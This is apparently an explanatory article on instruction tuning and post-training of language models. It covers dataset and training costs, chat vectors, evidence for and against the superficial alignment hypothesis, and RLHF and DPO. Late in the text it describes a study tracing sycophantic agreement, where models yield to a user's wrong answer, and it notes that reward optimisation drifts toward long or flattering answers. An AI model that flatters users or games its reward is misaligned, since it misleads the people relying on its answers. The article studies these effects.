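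Training GPT-3 on this material worked anyway. On 119 tasks it had not trained on, its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Most of the faulty examples were partly right or at least in the right format, and plain GPT-3 did poorly on these tasks largely because it produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop.

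When two researchers graded answers to a more practical set of 252 requests, most of the benefit came from about the first 16,000 training instructions. Improving the training answers helped more than adding new ones. The tuned model improved by 10% when Wang and colleagues had text-davinci-003, a newer InstructGPT model, rewrite all the outputs. LIMA later took this further, using only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

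The data cost about $600 to generate, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service charged $338 for the training. At OpenAI's price of two cents per thousand tokens, $600 buys 30 million tokens, but the finished dataset has only about 3 million words. Much of the money must have paid for sending the same kinds of worked examples with every request, and for output that the filters threw away.

### The demonstrations of 2023

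Stanford's Alpaca removed most of this waste. According to the notes to its code, the team asked for 20 instructions at a time, skipped the sorting step and generated one example per instruction. They also switched from plain GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, so the method became distillation instead of training on self-generated data. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues reported in *Alpaca* (2023) that the 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight Llama took three hours on eight A100s, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100, and cost less than $100.

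A few weeks later, a group from several universities released Vicuna, a model trained on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT sessions. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team converted the web pages back to formatted text, removed inappropriate and low-quality conversations, and split the long ones. They raised the maximum length of an example from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048 and trained on all the chatbot's replies in a conversation.

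Vicuna had only a third more examples than Alpaca, but LMSYS said Vicuna's dataset was 40 times as large. A full conversation is much longer than one instruction with a short answer, so the number of examples in a dataset is a poor guide to the cost of training on it. The run took a day on eight A100s. LMSYS cut the cost of the 13-billion-weight version from around $1,000 to $300 by renting spot instances, which are spare machines that the cloud company can take back at any moment. When that happened, LMSYS's software saved progress and moved the job elsewhere.

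| Model | Examples | Data cost | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with Self-Instruct | 82,439 | about $600 | $338 |
| Alpaca 7B | 52,000 | under $500 | under $100 |
| Vicuna 7B | 70,000 conversations | none listed | about $140 |
| Vicuna 13B | 70,000 conversations | none listed | about $300 |

These prices exclude pretraining the base model, which was by far the largest expense. LMSYS reports that pretraining the 13-billion-weight Llama took 135,000 GPU-hours. Tuning it into Vicuna took a day on eight GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, about one seven-hundredth as much.

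In March 2023, the software company Databricks built its first Dolly model as a test of Alpaca's dataset on GPT-J, a 2021 base model with 6 billion weights. Training took about half an hour on one multi-GPU machine. For Dolly 2.0 the following month, thousands of Databricks employees wrote about 15,000 examples. Because the new data contained no OpenAI output, companies could use the model commercially.

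In May 2023, University of Washington researchers introduced QLoRA and used it to make Guanaco, tuning a Llama model with 65 billion weights on a single 48 GB GPU in 24 hours. Alpaca, about a ninth of the size, had needed eight larger GPUs. Guanaco's training data was about 9,000 conversations from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote both sides of the dialogue.

### The same job in 2025 and 2026

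Tuning methods have changed less than the base models they are applied to. Rank and colleagues use four base models small enough to tune on one H100 GPU: Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, SmolLM3 with 3 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. A full ten-hour session costs up to about $30.

Training Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours, at up to about $4 each. An H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100 at 16-bit arithmetic and rents for less, so the same run would now cost around $20 to $25.

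Developers save more on data, because they can often download a suitable dataset instead of making one. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) used 220,000 maths examples from the open data for Tülu 3, and about 14,500 examples each in Malagasy and Sinhala from Aya, a multilingual collection. For Turkish, it used 6.5% of the 2.58 million open examples available. Other open datasets, such as Magpie, consist entirely of text from official instruct models.

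If no dataset suits the task, an open-weight model can generate one on rented hardware, but this may take longer than the tuning. *REFINE-AF* (2025) started from the same 175 tasks as Self-Instruct and used Llama 2 and Mistral models, with reinforcement learning to improve the output. Generating 15,000 instructions took about 20 days on a single A100, and no later stage took more than five days. That is very slow, at about two minutes per instruction. More efficient software would probably speed it up a great deal, and using a paid teacher model avoids the wait.

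With a hosted training service, the developer uploads a file of examples and gets back a tuned model or an adapter. These services commonly charge by the training token, as OpenAI did for Self-Instruct. Each dollar charged per million tokens adds $75 to the cost of the 75-million-token job above. A hosted service can easily cost several times as much as a rented GPU, but for a single small job it is often worth the extra money because it saves a day or two of installing software and fixing memory errors.

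### Copying the tuning from another model

Sometimes a developer can skip training altogether. Suppose a group takes the base version of Llama 2 and pretrains it further on Chinese text. The group now has a better base model for Chinese, but Meta tuned its official chat model from the old base. The group can subtract the old base's weights from the official chat model's weights and add the difference to its own model:

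$$\theta_{\text{new chat}} = \theta_{\text{new base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The part in brackets is the *chat vector*, and $\alpha$, usually 1, sets its strength. Suppose Meta's tuning moved one weight from 0.20 to 0.23, while the further pretraining moved it from 0.20 to 0.18. With $\alpha = 1$, that weight in the new chat model is 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21. Repeating this sum for every weight takes minutes on an ordinary computer with enough memory.

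The two bases must have the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. They must also be different models, because if the new base is the old one, applying the formula at full strength returns the official instruct model.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, tested this on two Llama 2 models with 13 billion weights and further pretraining in Chinese. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, using 80,000 Chinese examples from GPT-4 for the first model and an existing fine-tuned version of the second. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions from 0 to 10:

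| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat vector only | 7.03 | 7.07 |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.13 | 7.58 |
| Fine-tuning, then chat vector | 7.37 | 7.86 |

Combining fine-tuning with the vector gave the best results both times, while the vector alone beat fine-tuning alone once and lost to it once. The vector also transferred some of Meta's safety training. On test prompts about insults, the first model gave unsafe answers 66% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 13.5% with the vector alone.

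The main problem was that the vector also shifted answers toward English. With the vector alone, the second model answered in Chinese on only 65% of the general questions and 21% of the safety prompts. At half strength, nearly all its answers were in Chinese, but its score fell from 7.07 to 4.61. Fine-tuning first and then adding the vector at half strength solved both problems, with a score of 7.89, but the method then no longer avoids training. Human graders did not check any of these scores.

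Another use is to move tuning to a new version of the same model. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, took the difference between Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and its base, and added it to the Llama 3.1 base. These are some of the results for the version with 70 billion weights, in per cent:

| Test | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base + difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
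|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.3 | 92.3 | 95.4 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| **Average of all 12 tests** | **76.2** | **75.9** | **80.1** |

Cao and colleagues highlight that the combined model achieves about 95% of the performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct, but the older Llama 3 Instruct, which was already available, does too. Adding the difference turned the new base model into a working assistant and doubled its HumanEval score, but the result was no better an assistant than Llama 3 Instruct, which supplied the difference. Meta's newer post-training greatly improved scores on MATH, a test of competition maths, and the combined model missed this gain because it copied the older post-training.

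The method is more useful when the new base model has been trained on information that the old one hasn't. Cao and colleagues also pretrained Llama 3.1 further on a document it had never seen, then added the difference between the official instruct and base models. The resulting model correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the official instruct model answered none correctly. The smaller version, with 8 billion weights, did worse on some other tests, and its HumanEval score fell from 69.5 to 60.4.

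Lin and colleagues investigated how similar the two bases have to be. They took five checkpoints (saved copies) from the pretraining of Olmo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on the same maths data, and added the resulting differences to the other checkpoints. For the final checkpoint, the GSM8K scores were:

| What they did to the final checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5 |
| Added the difference from the earliest checkpoint | 19.6 |
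| Added the difference from the end of the first pretraining stage | 70.3 |
| Added the difference from the middle of the second stage | 77.1 |
| Fine-tuned it directly | 75.5 |

Adding the weight difference from a closely related model worked slightly better than direct training, but using one from a distantly related model severely damaged performance. Weaker base models also benefited less. At the end of its first training stage, Olmo 2 scored 24.4 by itself, 39.8 with the best borrowed difference and 60.4 after direct fine-tuning.

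A developer who can train the model further can recover from a bad match. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model that had dropped to 19.6 reached 78.6, above the 75.5 from direct fine-tuning alone. But the comparison unfairly favors the recovered model, because the borrowed difference came from earlier training on the same examples.

Developers still use the method, mostly for languages that official releases handle poorly. *EstLLM* (2026) continued pretraining a Llama model on Estonian, tuned it on instructions and preferences, and then added a scaled chat vector. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) applied the same subtraction to a reasoning model to give Japanese models some of that model's post-training.

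A recent variant gets around the need for matching architectures. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) generates training text by comparing the probabilities that an instruct model and its base give to each possible next token $v$. It favours tokens that post-training made more likely. For a small weight difference $\Delta\theta$, the gap between the two models is approximately

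$$\log p_{\text{instruct}}(v) - \log p_{\text{base}}(v) \approx \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(v)$$

The text reflects the same difference that the chat vector would add directly to the weights. A model of any size or architecture can train on the text, but the developer has to pay for generating it and for an ordinary fine-tuning run.

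## Does instruction tuning teach new abilities or bring out ones the base model has?

Alpaca became a passable assistant after three hours of training on 52,000 short examples, which can't have taught it much chemistry or history. The usual explanation is that its base model, Llama, had already learned these subjects in pretraining, and tuning only got the model to use that knowledge on request. If tuning does only this, an outsider with a good base model and a small dataset should get close to an official release. If it also teaches new abilities, a developer with far more data has an advantage that outsiders can't cheaply copy.

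### The LIMA experiment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the *superficial alignment hypothesis* in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (here meaning post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text comes in many formats, such as news reports, quizzes and arguments between strangers. On this view, tuning teaches the model to use one of these formats, the helpful answer, and little else.

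If instruction tuning brings out abilities the base model already has, a small dataset should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tuned the 65-billion-weight Llama on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from highly rated Stack Exchange answers, wikiHow articles and short fiction on Reddit, wrote another 200 themselves, and picked 50 from an academic dataset. They made the requests as varied as possible but kept the answers in the tone of a helpful assistant.

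Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 requests. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. LIMA's answer was rated equal or better in 46% of comparisons with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also beat a version of the same Llama model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. This comparison is the most informative because only the tuning data differed.

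The test may also have been a bit easy. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test requests and, according to a footnote, had "significant contact" with the members who wrote training examples. Still, in a hand check of 20 requests unlike any in the training set, LIMA failed on only 20%, compared with 12% in a general sample of 50.

Two further experiments fit the hypothesis. When Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller Llama on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, the quality of its replies didn't improve, but filtering out bad answers raised its score by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA could also hold a conversation to some extent, although none of its 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange. It failed on 15 of 42 turns, and after the team retrained it with 30 conversations added, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model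 to converse, so it presumably had most of that ability already.

### Changing few weights, or none

Methods that alter only a small part of the model also support the view that instruction tuning brings out existing abilities. LoRA, for example, can achieve most of the effect of full fine-tuning with an adapter about half a per cent of the model's size. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because such an adapter for a model with 8 billion weights still takes up 88 MB, enough to store a great deal of new material.

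A prompt can do much of what instruction tuning does, with no training at all. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how often a chat model and its base disagree. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token in those answers, given the text before it. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about style, with words like "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or the openings of refusals. They also became rarer as an answer went on, so once an answer had started in the right manner, the base model would mostly have continued it the same way.

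So Lin and colleagues tried to set the manner with a prompt. They wrote a system prompt and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all, and put this text in front of every request. The answers in the examples imitate ChatGPT: they restate the question in a friendly way, give a numbered list and end with a short summary. GPT-4 graded the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth, and ChatGPT graded safety. These are the averages:

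| Base model | Bare template | Three-example prompt | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not listed | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models did better with the prompt than with the developer's own post-training. But one of the six graded qualities was how engaging the answer is, and the examples in the prompt were meant to produce engaging, well-organised answers. The prompted models remained weak at maths and programming, and Lin and colleagues say these tasks may still require tuning.

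Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went at the question from the other side, by making the training data worse. In one experiment they deleted all the instructions from the LIMA dataset and trained on the answers alone. In others they trained on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title. They compared each model with the same base model tuned normally on LIMA, so a win rate of 50% would mean that the damage to the data made no difference:

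| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python snippets | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model fine-tuned only on answers, without the requests, has no chance during tuning to learn which answer goes with which request, so it must have learned that in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by giving models an instruction and two good answers, one of which belonged to a different instruction. The Llama 2 base model assigned the higher probability to the right answer 80.4% of the time, and the tuned model did so 77.4% of the time. The base model can already match answers to requests, but it assigns any such answer a lower probability than another line of quiz questions.

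Oddly, a model trained only on poems writes a biography in ordinary prose when asked for one, and writes verse only when the request resembles its training data. Training on chess games has almost no effect, perhaps because a list of moves has too little in common with a normal answer.

Hewitt and colleagues got Llama 2 to follow instructions without training, by adjusting its output probabilities with three handwritten rules. The first gradually raises the probability of ending the response, the second penalises repetition, and the third raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. The result won 24.4% of its comparisons, which is ten times the base model's rate but still makes it a fairly bad assistant.

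Earlier results had suggested that tuned models depend less on the content of their training instructions than their developers assumed. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained models on task descriptions stripped of everything except the permitted outputs, or on examples with wrong answers. These models did about as well as those trained with proper instructions. With little training data, an instruction-tuned model scored 43% on new classification tasks, compared with 42.6% for random guessing and 30% for the untuned model. Much of what the model learned from tuning was evidently which labels it could answer with.

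### Where the hypothesis falls short

Most of these results measure how good a chat answer looks, which is where a hypothesis about style should do well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, chose tasks with checkable answers. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, programming, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising with more data, roughly along a power law:

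$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is a constant that differs by model and task. If $b$ were 10, doubling the data would multiply the score by $2^{0.1}$, or about 1.07, and each further gain of about 7% would require doubling the data again.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error to see what was improving. Formatting errors levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

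They also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% right on GSM8K, a maths test, and the maths version got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same test questions, it preferred the LIMA version in 84.4% of cases and the maths version in 0.24%, favouring a pleasant chatbot style over correctness. Such win rates are therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis. LIMA's own evidence also consisted largely of preference comparisons, though mostly with human judges.

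However, the rising curves don't establish that tuning teaches maths, because a model could already have the skill and need thousands of examples before it uses it reliably. Another result in the same study supports this possibility. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote 100 questions about news events after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's knowledge supposedly ends. The base model answered 8 correctly. After tuning on multi-step questions unrelated to these events, it answered 32 correctly. Unless it had become much better at guessing, the base model must have already known some of the answers it got wrong.

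Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to draw a line between the superficial part of post-training and the rest. A language model does most of its work in a long stack of layers, which turn the text so far into a list of numbers $h$. A single final matrix $W$ then converts $h$ into a score for each possible next token:

$$\text{scores} = W h$$

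They froze the whole stack and retrained only $W$, using the official Llama 2 chat model's probabilities as the target. The altered matrix can make the model prefer one word over another, but it can't change how the layers combine information from different parts of the text. Whatever it recovers of the chat model's advantage therefore counts, on their definition, as superficial. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

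| | Maths, 7B | Maths, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| Base model tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| Base model with new output matrix | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Official chat model | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

On average, the new matrix recovered 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. It recovered all of the improvement on tests for toxic and unsafe output. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training is largely but not entirely superficial.

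In one of their examples, a question asks for the total price of three orders of pastries. The base model adds up the prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the new output matrix, it works step by step and gets all three subtotals right, but then adds $204, $160 and $330 to make $894. The chat model gets the correct total, $694. The change of style corrected the base model's method, leaving one wrong digit in the total.

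That digit also shows a weakness in counting tokens as Lin and colleagues did. The base model would have picked the same token as the chat model through most of the solution, but a different one at the 6. The count gives that difference no more weight than a difference over "However", even though the 6 determines whether the answer is right.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bytes

By this point, supporters were counting examples, weights or prompts, critics were measuring scores, and nobody had defined "superficial" in a way that covered all of these measures. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose a common measure, the amount of information someone has to add to a model to make it good at a task.

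They define a task $T$ as a collection of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school maths, the inputs are word problems and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The *complexity* of the task at a target score $\delta$ is then the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. If the program may also use a model's weights $\theta$ for free, the definition becomes

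$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to the weights. A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would have to be enormous, since it needs to understand English. With a good language model at hand, a few lines might do. The difference $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks are complex by themselves but become simple once a program can use a pretrained model.

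No procedure can find the shortest possible program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the size and score of each. Every program they found puts an upper limit on the complexity. They used three recipes, which correspond to the older arguments for the hypothesis:

- The program contains a prompt and puts it in front of each question.
- The program contains training examples and tunes the model on them before answering.
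- The program contains a finished LoRA adapter and attaches it to the model.

They compressed the prompts and training examples using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so text the model predicts well compresses to fewer bits. The length excludes standard software libraries and all the computation used to find the program.

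The programs were very short. Without one, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. The model's weights take up about 64 GB at 16 bits each, over 400,000 times as much as the larger program. In English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

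The results for programs of different sizes also suggest how Zhou and Raghavendra can both be right. The first few hundred bytes account for most of the gain. Going from 545 bytes to 151 kilobytes adds six points, and even the largest programs hardly improved on that. A model needs only a little information to reach a good score, but it may need far more to reach an excellent one.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training. With random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6% but needed about 600 kilobytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about one kilobyte hardly changed the score. They interpret this to mean that pretraining makes strong performance reachable and post-training lets a far shorter program reach it.

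This describes the results well, with a few complications. Post-training for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the other model in this comparison, included training data for both main tests, so the finished models needed little help with them. The best program found for the pretrained SmolLM3 scored 58.4% on GSM8K, while the best for the post-trained version scored 82.8%. Either post-training added something that no small program could, or the search missed better programs.

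The search may have missed a much shorter program. The program behind SmolLM3's 58.4% was 6.2 GB long, about the size of the model itself, so it presumably contained a complete set of new weights. Those weights came from training on a dataset of about 4 MB. In principle, a program could store the dataset instead and redo the training, which would make it more than a thousand times shorter.

The new definition settles part of the argument by putting examples, adapters and prompts on one scale. On that scale, decent scores on these three tasks require very little added information. The definition also weakens Chen and colleagues' dividing line, because a new output matrix is larger and less effective than other ways to adapt the model. For Llama 2 7B, that matrix has about 131 million entries, three times as many as a typical LoRA adapter. There is no obvious reason why a change to the last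 layer should count as superficial when a much smaller change elsewhere does not.

But someone still has to decide how short the program must be and how well it must perform, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to pick a cutoff. A small number of bytes also doesn't rule out a new ability. The rules of an unfamiliar card game fit on a page, and a model that has read them can play a game it couldn't play before. People will disagree about whether that is a new skill or an old skill with new information, and measuring program length can't settle the question.

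### Base models that have already seen chatbots

Much of this evidence is harder to interpret if the base model has already read instruction data during pretraining, because a handful of examples may then only bring out behavior it learned from that data. Chatbot transcripts have spread across the web since 2022, and Hewitt and colleagues note that it is becoming common for developers to add instruction data to pretraining on purpose. They couldn't be sure whether Meta had done this with Llama 2, so they repeated everything on OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got similar results. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of their experiments on checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, which should help, since developers tend to add such data later.

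Neither precaution removes transcripts that people posted online. To exclude those completely, a model has to learn from text that is older than chatbots. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931: books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also avoided ready-made instruction datasets, which would have taught it modern facts and modern ideas of what an assistant is. Their post-training had three stages:

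1. They turned old reference works with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing, into pairs of instructions and responses, and fine-tuned the base model on them in a simple chat format.
2. They generated requests of various kinds, such as summarising a document, and had talkie answer them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and direct preference optimization, a form of preference tuning, made the better ones more likely.
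3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 converse with talkie, kept the better conversations and fine-tuned talkie on those.

During the second stage, the judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, on requests that weren't part of the training. So a model can become a conversation partner without having read chatbot transcripts in pretraining, though it's less clear how easily. The first stage, which resembles LIMA's recipe with older sources, left talkie with a poor rating of about 2.0. That might mean modern base models convert quickly partly because they were trained on the modern web. But talkie is also a weaker model in general, partly because much of its text comes from error-ridden scans. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on web text. Putting it through the same three stages would have been the obvious test, but they don't report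 doing so.

Claude supplied both the rating and the training signal, so some of the increase will reflect Claude's preferences. After this stage, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights wrote in listicles, a style the tuning introduced, since it is unlikely to have come from older texts such as Edwardian etiquette manuals. The pretraining text also included some modern facts from misdated documents, and talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany.

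The talkie project also suggests what happens when an ability is missing from pretraining. Levine and colleagues showed their old-text models several Python functions as examples and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts per problem. The models did far worse than matching models trained on web text. Their only correct solutions were one-line programs or small edits to the examples. The best solution changed a plus to a minus, turning a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. That is impressive for a model trained on text that predates modern computers, but it is far from general programming ability. Tuning on thousands of examples would surely achieve more than showing several in a prompt. Still, the web-trained models received the same kind of help and did much better, so most of their skill must have come from pretraining.

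### Looking inside the model before and after tuning

Researchers can also compare the internal workings of a base model and its official instruct version. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies why models give in when a user states a wrong answer. It examines *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them.

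The researchers gave the model multiple-choice science questions that it could answer, once plainly and once with a wrong answer asserted beforehand. They then took a single head's output from the plain run, inserted it into the misleading run, and measured how far this moved the model back towards the right answer. A complete recovery counts as 1. A similar test with two answer labels swapped, and no opinion in the prompt, identified the heads that look up the answer. These heads sit in the later layers, while the ones that carry the stated opinion come earlier. Running the same tests on the base model gave this comparison:

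| | Heads that look up the answer | Heads that carry the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 9 | 7 |
| Correlation between the two models | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Average effect in the base model | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average effect in the instruct model | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Post-training barely changed the mechanism for finding answers, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. The heads that respond to a stated opinion also existed before post-training, but their influence more than doubled. That increase is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked the ten heads that were strongest in the instruct model and compared them with the same ten in the base model. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the instruct model than in the base model. By either measure, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism,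 which in this case made the model more easily swayed by a user's mistake.

Word use shows a similar pattern. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, asked Qwen3 1.7B open-ended personal questions, such as what fascinates it, and counted how many answers contained certain words:

| Word | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| experience | 15% | 35% |
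| understanding | 16% | 34% |
| philosophy | under 9% | 34% |
| reality | under 9% | 31% |
| existence | under 9% | 27% |
| meaning | under 9% | 25% |

The instruct model tends strongly toward philosophy of mind, while the base model does so mildly at most. But the words in the table were chosen because the instruct model uses them so often, so they were always likely to show an increase over the base model. The prompts also differed. The base model produced gibberish when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave it questions in the chat template, so they used plain text for the base model and the template for the instruct model. They accept that this mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the format. They say a fairer comparison would give the base model a few example exchanges first, but they have not run it.

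## What goes into an official instruct release?

After instruction tuning, Olmo 3 7B solved 6.7% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for strong high-school students. The finished Instruct model solved 44.3%. The gain came from preference tuning and then reinforcement learning, two further stages that a basic quick fine-tune doesn't have.

Instruction tuning only gives a model good answers to copy. The model never trains on bad answers marked as bad, and nothing scores its own answers. Each later method supplies some of this missing feedback.

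### Learning a reward from people's rankings

InstructGPT's developers trained it in three stages in 2022, and Lambert treats this recipe as canonical. After instruction tuning, they trained a *reward model*, a language model altered to output a single score for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token.

A reward model learns from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one or give it a consistent mark. If the model scores the preferred answer $r_c$ and the other one $r_r$, it predicts that a person would choose the first with probability

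$$P = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

Training lowers $-\log P$ over all the labelers' comparisons. The probability $P$ depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give 73%, as do scores of 12 and 11.

In the third stage, the chat model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers, so no person has to read them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps. It tries to maximise

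$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the copy. If an answer scores 3 but has become 20 times as likely as it was under the copy, a $\beta$ of 0.2 takes 0.6 off its score. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce more and more of whatever the reward model overrates, such as long or flattering answers.

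The method works, but it is hard to run because the developer has to keep up to four models in memory: the one in training, the frozen copy, the reward model, and a *value model* that PPO uses to predict how well an unfinished answer will score.

### Direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, dates from 2023 and needs neither a reward model nor any new answers during training. It relies on a bit of algebra. The model that maximises the objective above has a known form:

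$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Any language model therefore implies a reward for every answer. Putting this reward into the formula for comparisons cancels the prompt term and leaves a loss that a developer can compute directly:

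$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Here is an invented example with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Log-probability of the whole answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −18 |
| After some training | −19 | −21 |
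| Change | +1 | −3 |

Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. After training, the bracket equals 1 − (−3) = 4, multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.4, and the loss is 0.51. The rejected answer started out about 7.4 times as likely as the chosen one, and now the chosen one is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one.

The loss would also be 0.51 if the chosen answer had fallen to −21 and the rejected one to −23. DPO only widens the gap between the two, so it can make a good answer less likely as long as the bad one drops further. This may be one reason too much DPO harms performance. Olmo 3's developers found that performance peaks at a certain number of pairs and then declines, so they tested various dataset sizes as well as learning rates.

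They also found that the pairs can be useful even when the good answers aren't. They took a development version of the 7B Think model and collected answers from two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion weights and one with only 0.6 billion. According to *Olmo 3*, these were the average scores on ten tests:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 70.3 |
| More instruction tuning, on the large model's answers | 64.5 |
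| DPO, preferring the large model's answers to the small one's | 72.9 |

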